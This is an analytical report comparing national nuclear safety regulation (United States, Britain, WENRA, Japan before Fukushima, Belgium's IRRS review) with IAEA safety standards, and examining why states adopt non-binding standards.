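In the United States, the NRC must require whatever is needed to reach the legal threshold of adequate protection, regardless of cost. Beyond that threshold, its "backfit" rule generally lets it impose a change on an existing reactor only if the change makes the reactor substantially safer and the gain justifies the cost. NRC commissioner William Ostendorff and Kimberly Sexton called adequate protection "a constant in a world of change" in the title of their article on the American response to Fukushima (*Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 91*, OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2013). The threshold makes it hard for an IAEA standard to replace an American rule, because showing that the standard is somewhat better is not enough.

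The commissioners had already ruled out the lower dose limit before the 2016 decision, which ended the update of the calculation methods. American rules therefore still use methods based on the ICRP's 1977 advice for most dose calculations, and methods from 1959 for releases from power reactors.

### References to IAEA texts in American guides

The NRC also issues regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting its rules. An IAEA team that reviewed the NRC in 2010 described how its staff handled international standards. Whenever the IAEA drafted or revised a standard, they wrote a "gap analysis" that covered three points:

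- whether the NRC had relevant rules or guidance
- whether other federal agencies had a position
- which differences could cause problems

The NRC used the results of the comparison to prepare its position for the IAEA's committees, and stored them in a database for staff to use when revising American rules or guides. In its strategic plan, the NRC intended both to adopt worthwhile improvements from international standards and to influence those standards in line with American objectives.

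The team suggested that the NRC evaluate the safety benefit of harmonizing its rules and guides with the IAEA's. NRC managers preferred to begin with the guides, and under a draft internal directive, staff were to consider IAEA standards when updating them. The team also heard that the NRC was considering updating its radiation protection rules in light of the IAEA's work. The team thought this update could become a model for other subjects, but the NRC abandoned it six years later.

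Many newer NRC guides contain a short section listing the IAEA documents that the staff considered. Plants do not have to follow the listed documents, or even the NRC guide itself. For example, *Qualification of Class 1E Battery Chargers, Inverters, and Uninterruptible Power Supply Systems* (2024) endorses a method from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for qualifying equipment that keeps a plant's vital circuits running when normal power fails. A plant may use a different method if it can justify the choice. The IAEA's Safety Guides also allow justified alternatives, so the two sets of guides can coexist without much conflict.

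### The 2025 executive order and the 2026 proposal

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations to speed up reactor construction. The order told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any radiation dose raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said these models lacked a "sound scientific basis". It told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

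In its July 2026 response, the NRC kept the linear model because it found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no better model ready for use. One analysis it cited concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual worker limit. However, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations and guidance altogether.

It objected that nobody knew when they had done enough. "Reasonably achievable" had gradually come to mean that an employer should use any available means of reducing doses, and some companies spent far more than the NRC's benchmark. Under the proposed "graded approach", duties would begin at set doses. An employer would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor individuals who might receive more than 5 mSv. Further measures would depend on cost. Under planned guidance, $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) would be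 a reasonable price for avoiding one person-rem, meaning 10 mSv to one person or 1 mSv to each of ten. An employer could decline to install a $50,000 shield that avoided five person-rem, since that reduction would be worth only $26,000.

The NRC (2026) stressed in its announcement that the existing dose limits would stay. The proposal would keep the ordinary limits, but it would also create a "planned occupational dose limit extension", under which a worker could use allowance left over from earlier years.

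| | IAEA limit | Present American rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years | 50 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year |
| Most in a single year | 50 mSv | 50, or 100 with a "planned special exposure" | 100 with an extension |
| Most in five years | 100 mSv | 250, not counting special exposures | 250 with extensions |

Under the proposal, an employer who needed a welder for a difficult repair could authorize a dose of up to 100 mSv that year, even if the welder had received 10 mSv in each of the previous four years. That would be twice the IAEA's limit for a single year, and the five-year total of 140 mSv would also exceed the IAEA's limit. Employers can already ask workers to accept such doses as special exposures, but the paperwork is heavy and the NRC has received no report of anyone doing so since 1991. The proposed extension is meant to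 be easier to use, though it would exclude minors and women who have declared a pregnancy.

The NRC argues that its graded approach satisfies Requirement 11 of GSR Part 3, the IAEA's radiation protection standard, which calls for "optimization" of protection. It concludes that the approach therefore satisfies Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable. The argument has some force because the IAEA's definition of optimization takes economic factors into account, and setting a price per person-rem is one way to do that.

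But the proposal defines the graded approach as a way to ensure that nobody exceeds a limit, whereas optimization means reducing doses that are already within the limit. For the public, the NRC states that "Dose reduction below this limit in and of itself is not necessary" to ensure health and safety. That statement is hard to reconcile with Requirement 11. Even if the graded approach did satisfy Requirement 11, the American worker limits would still be looser than those in the same IAEA standard.

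The proposal would bring American practice closer to international advice in one respect. Employers could calculate doses by the ICRP's more recent methods without asking for individual approval. The NRC had given up on requiring those methods ten years earlier.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening the protections based on it. The NRC replies that the standards are sound and that the problem is how people have applied them. It estimates that the changes would save the whole industry only about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 90-odd power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. The NRC expects other benefits it could not quantify, but the estimate is little evidence that ALARA has been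 a major obstacle to nuclear power.

Public comments closed on 31 August, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. The executive order had set a November 2026 deadline for final rules. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA, Fortune (2026) reported in July.

### British assessment principles

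Britain has few detailed design rules to compare with the IAEA's. British safety law and the conditions of its licence require an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and to set out its reasoning in a safety case. Inspectors judge that case against the Safety Assessment Principles of ONR, the British regulator. ONR has benchmarked both these principles and its more detailed Technical Assessment Guides against IAEA standards.

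In benchmarking, the reviewers look for a British principle that covers each relevant IAEA requirement, and consider a change if they find a gap. The wording does not have to match. Under the British principle on single failures, for instance, no random failure anywhere in a safety system should stop the system from performing its function, in any state of the plant that the operating rules normally permit. Like Requirement 25 of SSR-2/1, it covers a broken pipe as well as a broken pump. It also covers a plant with one pump out for repair, which Requirement 25 does not mention. This principle is at least as demanding as the IAEA requirement, although it uses "should" rather than "shall".

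Neither text binds the operator directly, but an inspector who finds that a plant lacks something other countries treat as good practice can ask why. The operator then has to provide what is missing, show that it has achieved the same safety in another way, or show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This applies to old reactors as well as new ones because the operator has to review the safety case periodically.

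The weakness of the British method is that an outsider cannot tell from the principles alone whether a plant meets a given IAEA requirement. That depends on the safety case and on how rigorously the inspector challenged it.

ONR also helps to write the standards it benchmarks against. It publishes IAEA drafts on its website, collects comments from British companies and others, and sends the results to the IAEA through its committee members.

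### WENRA's reference levels

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) made this kind of comparison jointly. Its members are the heads of national regulatory bodies, and it has no power to make law. They worked through the IAEA standards and selected about 600 safety topics, for which they agreed common "reference levels", short statements of what a country should require of its existing reactors. Seventeen regulators took part, and together they oversaw more than 150 operating reactors.

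In December 2005 the heads of these bodies signed a pledge, printed in WENRA's *Harmonization of Reactor Safety* (2006), to improve and harmonize their regulatory systems by 2010 "using as a minimum, the reference levels". They also promised to revise the levels as knowledge improved and to influence the IAEA's standards where appropriate. Each country could keep its own legal system and wording as long as it reached the agreed level, and could exceed it.

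The pledge rested on a comparison of each country's position with every level, covering both what its rules required and what its plants actually had. WENRA used three grades:

- **A:** the country met the level.
- **B:** there was a difference, but the country could justify it on safety grounds.
- **C:** there was a difference that the country should remove.

Separating B from C is the most useful part of the scheme. It allows a country to achieve safety in its own way, but requires the national regulator to defend each difference to expert colleagues. Checking the rules and the plants separately also reveals good regulations that plants do not follow and good practices that operators could drop because no rule requires them.

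The IAEA team that reviewed the NRC in 2010 reported that "many" of the 17 regulators had finished the work and were applying the revised regulations, and it recommended the project to the NRC as a useful reference. The team did not say that all 17 had finished, and the deadline was the end of that year. This was quick progress for a promise with no legal force. The regulators had chosen the levels themselves and publicly committed to a date, so any that fell behind would have had to explain the delay to the others.

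Selecting from the IAEA standards can produce stricter rules than copying them. WENRA's reference levels, for example, are sometimes more specific than the IAEA texts behind them. After Fukushima, WENRA added levels on natural hazards that require a plant's design to cover floods, earthquakes and other natural events so severe that they are expected no more than once in 10,000 years. The IAEA's general requirements on hazards had let each state choose that frequency.

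### Japan before Fukushima

Japan adopted IAEA standards selectively and left out measures that could have limited the March 2011 accident. Two bodies shared regulatory work. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected plants, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and wrote the guides that NISA used in its reviews.

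By 2000 the IAEA's design requirements called for designers to identify accident sequences that could badly damage the core and to make reasonably practicable changes to prevent them or limit the harm. In 2003 its site evaluation requirements called for states to assess tsunami hazards using historical and prehistoric evidence from the region and comparisons with similar regions elsewhere.

Japan's rules on both subjects were weaker:

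| Subject | IAEA standards before 2011 | Japanese rules before 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents | Identify the sequences and take reasonably practicable measures | Operators took measures voluntarily, under a 1992 policy |
| Loss of all alternating current | Emergency power must be reliable | Designs had to cope with a short loss only |
| Tsunamis | Use historical and prehistoric evidence and comparable regions | A general duty to withstand tsunamis, with the method largely left to industry |
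| New knowledge about old plants | Review safety periodically and correct shortcomings where practicable | No clear legal power to impose new standards on existing reactors |

The rule on power loss dated from 1990. In a commentary on its design guide, the Nuclear Safety Commission explained that a plant did not need to prepare for a long blackout because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators. In practice, plants had to prepare only for a blackout of about 30 minutes, but the one at Fukushima Daiichi lasted for days.

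Fukushima Daiichi's original licence was based on a tsunami height of 3.1 metres, taken from a wave that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised its estimate to about 6 metres. In 2008, its engineers made a trial calculation using a government earthquake forecast and found that water could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO sent the method for further study instead of building defences, and reported the figure to the regulator, NISA, four days before the accident. The ground around the four damaged reactors was 10 metres above sea level, and the tsunami reached about 14 or 15 metres.

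A team of foreign regulators reviewed NISA at Japan's invitation in June 2007. They were broadly positive and described the legal framework as comprehensive. They recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role related to that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in writing guides. They found NISA independent in practice from the officials who promoted nuclear power, but suggested that the law make this clearer. They noted that measures against severe accidents were voluntary, and suggested that NISA continue to develop a systematic approach to them.

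The team had therefore noticed one of the gaps that mattered in 2011, but its phrase "continue to develop" conveyed little urgency because it implied that Japan was already on the right path. The team was reviewing the regulator, so it did not check whether any plant's sea wall was high enough. Japan did not host another mission of this kind until 2016.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "man-made" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission found that regulators had asked power companies to help write the justification for ignoring long blackouts. It also found that TEPCO had resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, where opponents could cite a stricter standard as proof that existing reactors were unsafe.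 The regulators had publicly insisted that the plants were safe, so they were reluctant to issue rules that implied otherwise.

The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in less accusatory language in its 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. The agency found that Japanese rules had not fully matched international practice on periodic safety reviews, hazard reassessment, severe accidents and safety culture. It also criticized a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. On tsunamis, it noted that very large earthquakes had struck comparable coasts elsewhere in recent decades, although most Japanese experts did not expect one off Fukushima.

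Copying the IAEA's standards word for word might not have prevented the accident. The standards of the time did not specify a height for sea walls, and the phrase "reasonably practicable" left a reluctant operator some discretion. The IAEA added its explicit requirement for an alternate power source after the accident. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake's centre, operated under the same Japanese rules and survived largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. But binding rules on severe accidents and regular reviews of hazards would have given NISA grounds to demand a response to the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate much sooner.

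Japan replaced both bodies with a single, more independent regulator in September 2012. It also changed the law so that operators must prepare for severe accidents and bring old reactors up to new standards. The regulator's new requirements took effect in July 2013.

### Equivalent safety or convenience

Established regulators say they keep their own rules mainly because they can achieve the same safety by other means, stable law helps everyone who has to follow it, and rebuilding old plants is expensive.

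The American rule on blackouts is good evidence for the claim of equivalent safety. Since 1988 the NRC has required each reactor to withstand a loss of all alternating current for a specified time, usually several hours. This rule was more concrete than the IAEA's design requirements of 2000. If the NRC had replaced it with the IAEA's text, it would probably have lost useful detail.

The argument from stability is also reasonable, but it is a poor defence for a rule when the evidence behind the rule has changed. Inspectors, companies and courts spend years working out what a rule means, and new wording can reopen disputes they have settled. An operator deciding whether to invest in a plant for another 20 years needs some idea of what the regulator will require. In Japan, however, concern for stability became a reason to avoid learning anything that might unsettle an existing licence.

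Cost matters too, since a company that spends heavily on a tiny reduction in risk has less left for a larger one. But the cost-benefit calculation depends on how likely the accident is, and the operator often supplies that estimate. If everyone assumes that a 15-metre tsunami will not happen, a wall against it will always look like a waste of money. A regulator that rejects an international standard on cost grounds should therefore have someone other than the operator check the hazard estimate.

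A regulator can best show that a difference from an IAEA standard is justified, rather than convenient, by naming the measure it uses instead. British inspectors can ask an operator to do this for a single plant, and WENRA's members had to do it for whole countries. Japan's regulators had no equivalent measure against a long blackout and relied on the belief that one would not happen. The NRC wrote its gap analyses mainly for its own staff. Publishing them, with a reason for each difference the NRC means to keep, would take little effort and let outsiders judge the reasons.

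By this test, the NRC could defend its 50 mSv worker dose limit while ALARA was in force, because the duty to reduce doses made up for the higher limit and dose records showed that it worked. If the NRC removes that duty but keeps the limit, those records will be weak evidence, because employers achieved the low doses under the old rule. The NRC would then need to show that the graded approach keeps doses as low, or reconsider the 20 mSv limit it rejected in 2012.

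## Why states adopt standards they are free to ignore

Most governments could ignore the IAEA safety standards without breaking any law, yet many copy them into their regulations or publicly commit to related texts. At least six explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for who adopts a standard and when.

| Explanation | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
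|---|---|---|
| It saves the cost of writing rules | Small regulators copy closely and large ones do not | Small regulators write their own rules |
| Vendors, lenders or neighbours demand it | Rules change just before a contract, loan or shipment | Deals go ahead without the rules |
| States gain influence in drafting | States that comment most adopt most | Frequent commenters keep their own rules |
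| Expert networks spread it | Regulators who meet regularly adopt similar rules at about the same time | Members of one network go separate ways |
| Governments protect their reputation after accidents | Adoption jumps after an accident, even where the same accident could not happen | Only countries with similar plants react |
| It protects against liability | Adoption is strongest where compliance is a defence in court | Operators have to pay either way |

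Researchers who study policy diffusion, meaning how governments come to copy one another, say that governments may learn from others' results, imitate countries they respect, compete for business or give in to pressure. A copied regulation looks much the same whatever the motive, so its timing is usually better evidence of why a government adopted it than its wording.

### Soft law and easy promises

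Anthony Wetherall, an IAEA lawyer writing in a personal capacity in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 75* (2005), reviewed why states choose non-binding codes over treaties. A government can accept a code without ratifying anything and can change course more easily later. Treaties are often slow. The 1997 protocol amending the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability needed only five ratifications to take effect, and took nearly six years to get them. (Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The two emergency treaties that followed Chernobyl were open for signature within four months of the start of negotiations.)

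The reasons a government might prefer soft law do not explain why it would comply. Wetherall argues that states are generally content to observe norms they have negotiated, because they would not have adopted them otherwise.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1996. If states agree only to what they would have done anyway, a high rate of compliance shows that the rules are undemanding, not that they work. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) illustrates the problem. By April 2026, 97 states had joined, according to the summary of its 2026 review meeting, but only about 30 countries operate nuclear power plants, so most parties had very little to change at home. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) reports that Liberia, which has no nuclear power plants, joined in the year to June 2025.

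David Victor, whose work Wetherall cites, argues that states keep treaties modest or vague because they want to comply with them. They are more willing to accept clear and ambitious commitments in non-binding form, so soft law may change their behaviour more. The nuclear texts fit the first part of this argument well, since the IAEA's Requirement 68 on alternate power sources is far more specific than anything in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But even a specific standard has no effect until a country adopts it and can enforce it.

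The objection about undemanding rules is also weaker where a country had no part in writing the text. Only eight states sent comments on the draft guide about regulatory bodies, so most countries that use it are adopting recommendations written by others, and some may have to change a lot to follow them. In those countries, the greater risk is that a government adopts the text sincerely but lacks the staff to apply it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two scholars of treaty compliance, argued in the 1990s that states break their commitments more often because the terms are ambiguous or they lack the capacity to comply than out of defiance.

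### The code of conduct on radioactive sources

The best-documented case of voluntary commitment is the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources, which covers the three most dangerous of the agency's five source categories. The code is separate from the safety standards but relies on them. The IAEA approved a first version in 2000 and strengthened it after the September 2001 attacks raised fears of a "dirty bomb" that would scatter radioactive material. The June 2003 G8 summit backed the conference that led to the new version, according to VCDNP's *Expanding Access to Peaceful Uses*, an account of a discussion at a Vienna research centre.

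In Tonhauser's comparison, the code gained 94 commitments between 2003 and March 2009, while the CNS gained 10 new parties and the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty on guarding nuclear material against theft, gained 47.

The CNS opened nine years before the code, so a fairer comparison measures each text from its own opening. The CNS had about 50 parties after four and a half years, and the code had 94 commitments after five and a half. The code therefore grew about one and a half times as fast as the CNS, rather than nine times as fast. The latest totals have nearly the same ratio. The IAEA counts 153 states that have written in support of the code, on a page with a status list dated August 2025, and the CNS has 97 parties.

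The 47 new parties to the physical protection treaty further weaken Tonhauser's argument. That treaty gained almost five times as many members as the CNS in those years, even though it had been open much longer, since 1980. The two treaties are equally binding, so legal form cannot explain the difference. Fear of terrorism probably does, since in September 2001 the UN Security Council called on states to join the anti-terrorism treaties. The same fear probably also led states to commit to the code, which had 77 commitments by 1 December 2005, according to the IAEA, and gained only 17 more over roughly the next three years.

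A commitment to the code also requires little of a state. The IAEA's General Conference urged each state to write to the Director General that it supported the Agency's efforts and was "working toward following the guidance" in the code, and recognised that this procedure had no legal force. A firmer letter proposed during the drafting would have had each state declare that it "will fully implement" the code. Under the adopted wording, a government can make its statement truthfully even if it takes decades to follow the guidance.

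States were slower to commit to the more specific guidance on importing and exporting radioactive sources. The General Conference endorsed it in September 2004 and, according to the published guidance, noted that more than 30 countries intended to work towards effective controls. By December 2005, only 13 had notified the Agency that they would act in accordance with it. Even allowing for the later start, these notifications arrived at about a third of the rate of letters about the code.

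Some commitments led to binding rules, as in the United States, but the number of letters does not show how many did. Two decades after the code, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, was still urging countries to require the protection of sources by law. Without such laws, NTI (2023) warned, "barriers to access for a determined terrorist remain frighteningly low".

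### A code that states would not accept

Governments do not accept every non-binding text. Member states did not agree on a second code, which an IAEA working group drafted to make it easier to transport radioactive material when ports and carriers refuse lawful shipments. Experts met in July 2024 to discuss the draft, and some states thought a code would be effective, according to WNTI's *IAEA Co-Chair's Report*.

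Its supporters turned to a shorter joint statement that countries could choose to sign. Anne Presta, a working group member from the French nuclear company Orano, said the drafters did not want "too many commitments for member states" (World Nuclear News, *Multinational effort to tackle denial and delay of shipments of radioactive material*). *White Paper aims to facilitate safe and secure transport of radioactive materials* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the problem was still unresolved a year later, when a white paper made further recommendations.

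Governments evidently expect even a non-binding code to place demands on them. The two codes differ in what a government would have to do. Most governments want to control dangerous sources anyway, and after 2001 they had a strong reason to be seen doing it. Helping radioactive cargo through a port can mean arguing with the reluctant people who run it, mostly for the benefit of a shipper or hospital that may be abroad. This is an inference from the outcome, but it fits the objection that states readily accept rules that require little of them.

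### Countries with only medical sources

Countries whose main radioactive material is in hospitals often have less choice about adopting the standards than it appears, because the outside body with the most leverage over them is the IAEA itself. Some 146 states have signed the agreement that makes the standards binding on operations the IAEA assists. Under Rays of Hope, its programme to expand cancer care, the Agency also helps regulators finish new regulations and ensure that radiation equipment and procedures meet its standards.

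The IAEA's leverage extends only to equipment supplied with its assistance, but national radiation rules normally cover privately bought machines as well. The more likely reason states adopt the standards is that a regulator who needs rules for one machine might as well apply them to all, and the IAEA's text is already written and free to read.

A small regulator that accepts a legal review and a database from the IAEA also has little reason to invent its own categories. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA gave 13 states written comments on their nuclear laws and gave 17 states, including Benin, Grenada and Togo, online help installing its software for tracking radiation sources and licences.

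Exporters may add some pressure. Under the import and export guidance, the exporting state seeks the importing state's consent before shipping a Category 1 radioactive source, the most dangerous kind. For a Category 2 source, it asks for confirmation that the buyer is authorised to have it. The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* web page supplies model forms for both. If nobody in the importing country has the authority to reply, a hospital could wait a long time for its source. But the forms are optional, and it is hard to establish how often an exporter has held back a shipment because of a weak regulator.

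Rich countries have relied more on offers of help. In a 2024 joint statement, US and European Commission bodies pledged to help states set up security regimes for radioactive material, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EC bodies call for enhanced security of radioactive sources* (2024).

A government may also see benefits at home. At the Vienna discussion, Maria Teresa Salabit described what the Philippines had gained from committing to the code. At the time, one Philippine institute both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, which is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's principle that regulators should be independent. The government did not have to separate the two roles before making the commitment.

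### First-time nuclear countries

In 2025, nearly 40 countries were between initial studies and building their first nuclear power plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. Adopting IAEA standards saves work, which is a strong motive for these countries because they have to write reactor rules while still hiring people who understand reactors. The IAEA is preparing a "generic roadmap" for them that sets out priorities, major steps and the staff and skills needed at each stage.

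Writing nuclear safety rules from scratch takes time and experience as well as money. The United Arab Emirates could afford to hire foreign experts, but it still used international standards in writing its regulations. It wanted to move quickly, and even a rich government cannot easily buy the decades of experience behind rules on equipment such as cooling pumps.

Vendors influence a newcomer's rules, but not always towards IAEA standards. A vendor has already designed its reactor to meet its home country's rules, so it would generally prefer the buyer to accept those. The Korean designers of the Emirati plant followed American guides for their safety report, and Türkiye's list for Akkuyu includes Russian rules alongside IAEA standards. An IAEA text can help a buyer resist a vendor's preferences, because the vendor did not write it alone. The Emirates passed its nuclear law three months before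 it chose a vendor, so the winning company could not have dictated the law, though the government surely knew that potential suppliers were watching.

There is less evidence about lenders. The World Bank, an obvious candidate for imposing safety conditions, refused to finance nuclear power until June 2025. In many projects the vendor's government is the lender, which makes it hard to separate pressure from lenders and pressure from vendors. Russia financed most of the cost of Bangladesh's first plant, where construction began in 2017. The IAEA (2025) reported that Bangladesh deposited a nuclear safety instrument with the Agency in September 2025, so Russia apparently did not make that instrument a condition of starting work.

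Pressure from neighbouring states has more clearly led to reviews than to changes in national rules. After years of Lithuanian objections to a nuclear plant near the border, Belarus let European regulators examine the plant in 2018. They used the European Union's "stress test" criteria, not a checklist of IAEA standards.

### Large established programmes

Countries with long-standing rules of their own save nothing by replacing them, and mostly keep them. But they put a lot of effort into drafting IAEA standards. According to Tonhauser, the Agency opened its committees to every member state to promote "broader adherence" to the standards, so its officials evidently expected states to be more willing to adopt texts they had helped write.

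There is little evidence that states adopt the standards because they helped to write them. The United States comments on drafts and sends staff to the committees, yet it has kept a worker dose limit two and a half times the IAEA's annual average. Many of the countries that copy the standards most closely rarely comment on drafts. The chance to influence the standards probably explains why large states attend the meetings, but it may also reduce their need to adopt anything, because a state that gets its own practice into the standard can comply without changing its rules.

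Expert networks explain adoption better, at least in Western Europe. The regulators in WENRA oversaw British gas-cooled reactors and Soviet-designed ones as well as the more common Western types, so no single vendor could have been behind their common reference levels. Many of them changed their regulations to match these levels. However, most of their countries were also in the European Union, and some regulators may have hoped that voluntary harmonisation would keep the EU from legislating.

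Regulators in Africa, Asia and Latin America also have networks, most of which the IAEA supports. In May 2025 a project of the Ibero-American regulators' forum finished a joint guide to licensing and inspecting proton therapy centres, which treat cancer with particle beams. This is a clear example of regulators sharing the work of writing rules, though the forum's members may still regulate such centres differently.

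Reputation is harder to isolate as a motive. Japan had reason to rewrite its law after Fukushima both to repair its reputation and because it had learned that its old rules did not work, and either motive would have produced the same reform. Pakistan is a clearer case because no accident prompted it to subscribe to the import and export guidance. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' statement, *Pakistan announces subscription to the IAEA's Supplementary Guidance*, presented the step as proof of "continued commitment to the latest international standards". Pakistan has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has more reason than most states to advertise its good conduct. Concern for reputation can evidently lead a state to adopt standards without an accident, though the statement is better evidence of how the government wanted the step to look than of what the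 step changed.

### The industry's case for aligned rules

Nuclear companies openly want countries to adopt more similar rules. On 28 October 2026 Sama Bilbao y León, who heads the World Nuclear Association, the industry's main international body, presented four priorities at an IAEA ministerial conference in South Korea:

- regulatory processes that are proportionate and timely
- more reliance on assessments by other trusted regulators
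- harmonised codes, standards and supply-chain requirements
- more investment in regulators' expertise

Bilbao y León said the industry was not seeking lower safety standards and that wider use of standardised reactor designs was compatible with independent national regulators.

The association's members would gain directly, since a vendor that sells one design in ten countries would like to avoid ten redesigns and ten full reviews. Regulators would gain something too, because engineers who can review a reactor are scarce. However, a second full review sometimes catches what the first one missed. A company and a regulator may also disagree about which checks are "proportionate" to the risk.

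The industry's complaints about transport in 2025 suggest that common standards would save vendors less than they hope. At an event the association helped organise during the IAEA's General Conference, a European Commission official said that carriers needed a licence in each country even within the EU. Michael Meier of Orano said that permits for sea shipments took between 2 and 20 days, and that some of the world's largest ports refused radioactive cargo in transit. These problems arise even though transport is the one field where nearly every country already uses the same IAEA text. Two countries with identical reactor rules could likewise each insist on their own licence and review.

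The industry's campaign shows that companies want alignment, but it does not show that they have obtained it. If vendors were the main reason states adopt the standards, they would probably have less left to campaign for by now.

### Liability

The international liability treaties leave power companies little reason to favour IAEA standards as a defence in court after an accident. Roland Dussart Desart, a Belgian official, explains in the same 2005 bulletin that under these treaties the operator is liable whether or not it was at fault. A company that met every IAEA standard would owe its victims the same compensation as one that had ignored them. In Japan, whose own law works in this way, fear of lawsuits was one reason TEPCO resisted stricter rules.

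Governments have also had little reason to fear liability, since no state brought a claim over Chernobyl. Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation for hospitals. The nuclear liability treaties generally exclude finished medical sources, so an injured patient may have to prove negligence under ordinary law, and a hospital that had followed recognised standards would have a better defence. But its lawyers would more naturally cite national rules or medical guidelines than IAEA standards.

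### How the explanations fare

| Explanation | First-time nuclear countries | Large established programmes | Medical sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the cost of writing rules | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Outside demands | Partly supported for vendors; conjecture for lenders and neighbours | Conjecture | Supported for the IAEA as supplier; conjecture for exporters |
| Influence in drafting | Contradicted | Explains attendance, not adoption | Contradicted |
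| Expert networks | Plausible | Supported in Western Europe | Plausible |
| Reputation | Conjecture | Partly supported | Plausible for the code of conduct |
| Protection against liability | Unlikely | Unlikely | Conjecture |

Saving work is the best-supported reason for adopting the standards because it explains why small regulators copy them and large ones do not. It also predicts that many countries will have good rules but too few people to apply them, since a shortage of staff makes copying attractive and enforcement difficult.

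The conclusion about lenders could change most easily. Loan agreements for nuclear plants are rarely public, and a few that made IAEA standards a condition would confirm what is now conjecture. The World Bank's return to nuclear finance may produce such agreements.

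## Checking how far a country follows the standards

A country's laws may follow IAEA standards even if its hospitals do not. Judging a claim that a country "follows IAEA standards" therefore requires knowing which standards and editions the claim covers and what the evidence for it measures.

| What the evidence measures | Where to look | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text in law | Laws, regulations and licences, compared with a named edition | Whether anyone enforces the text |
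| The regulator's practice | Reports by visiting regulators, staff numbers, inspection records | Whether operators comply |
| Practice at the plant | Reports by visiting plant experts, inspectors' findings | Other plants, and the same plant a few years later |
| Safety results | Radiation doses, reported events, accidents | Whether the standards caused the results |

A country can do well on one of these and badly on another, which is why WENRA graded national rules and plants separately. In 2023, for example, foreign reviewers told Belgium to require an independent check of a radiotherapy machine's calibration before doctors use it on patients. Belgian hospitals may already have been making that check. Another country might have the rule but no inspectors who ask about it. A hospital that skips the check could still treat patients correctly for years, as long as nobody makes a mistake in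 the calibration.

### An IRRS mission, step by step

Much of the public evidence about regulators comes from Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions, in which foreign experts compare a country's laws and regulatory work with the IAEA standards. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Belgium* (2023) shows how one of them went:

1. **Invitation.** The Belgian government asked for a mission in January 2020. The two sides met to agree its scope in January 2023.
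2. **Self-assessment.** The regulator, FANC, and its technical subsidiary, Bel V, compared their own work with the standards and drew up a preliminary action plan. They sent the team their material in April 2023.
3. **Visit.** Nineteen experts from 18 countries worked in Belgium from 19 to 30 June. They interviewed officials and watched regulatory work at sites including a power plant, a research reactor and a hospital.
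4. **Findings.** The team discussed its findings with the Belgian officials, let them read the draft report and settled their written comments with them before leaving.
5. **Follow-up.** Six experts, led by the same Canadian regulator, returned from 23 to 27 March 2026, according to an IAEA press release that appeared as Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026).

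The self-assessment matters because a review team with two weeks cannot read every regulation. The IAEA supplies software called SARIS for the self-assessment. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the latest version has 75 percent fewer questions. This should help small regulators complete the assessment.

The team's findings are either recommendations, which call on the government or regulator to act, or suggestions, which only ask them to "consider" acting. One suggestion concerned the government's 2018 policy statement on nuclear safety, which omitted the need for financial resources and a framework for research. The team cited GSR Part 1, the IAEA's Requirements for governments and regulators, under which a national policy "shall" take account of both. In a separate recommendation, it asked the government to ensure that FANC, the regulator, would have enough money under any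 circumstances, which would require changing the regulator's funding rather than just editing the policy statement.

### The Belgian counts

The 2023 team made 17 recommendations and 15 suggestions. In ten of the recommendations, it called for new or revised rules, for instance on informing the public about radiation risks and on reporting emergencies promptly. The other seven concerned money, timely government decisions, emergency exercises and how FANC managed its own work. The team addressed all 17 recommendations to the government or FANC, so they don't directly assess how well operators ran their reactors.

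By March 2026, Belgium had done enough for the follow-up team to close 14 of the 15 suggestions but only 8 of the 17 recommendations. Together that is 22 of 32, or 69 percent, but more than half of the recommendations, which are the firmer findings, were still open. This may be partly because a regulator can often act on a suggestion by itself, while a new royal decree needs the government.

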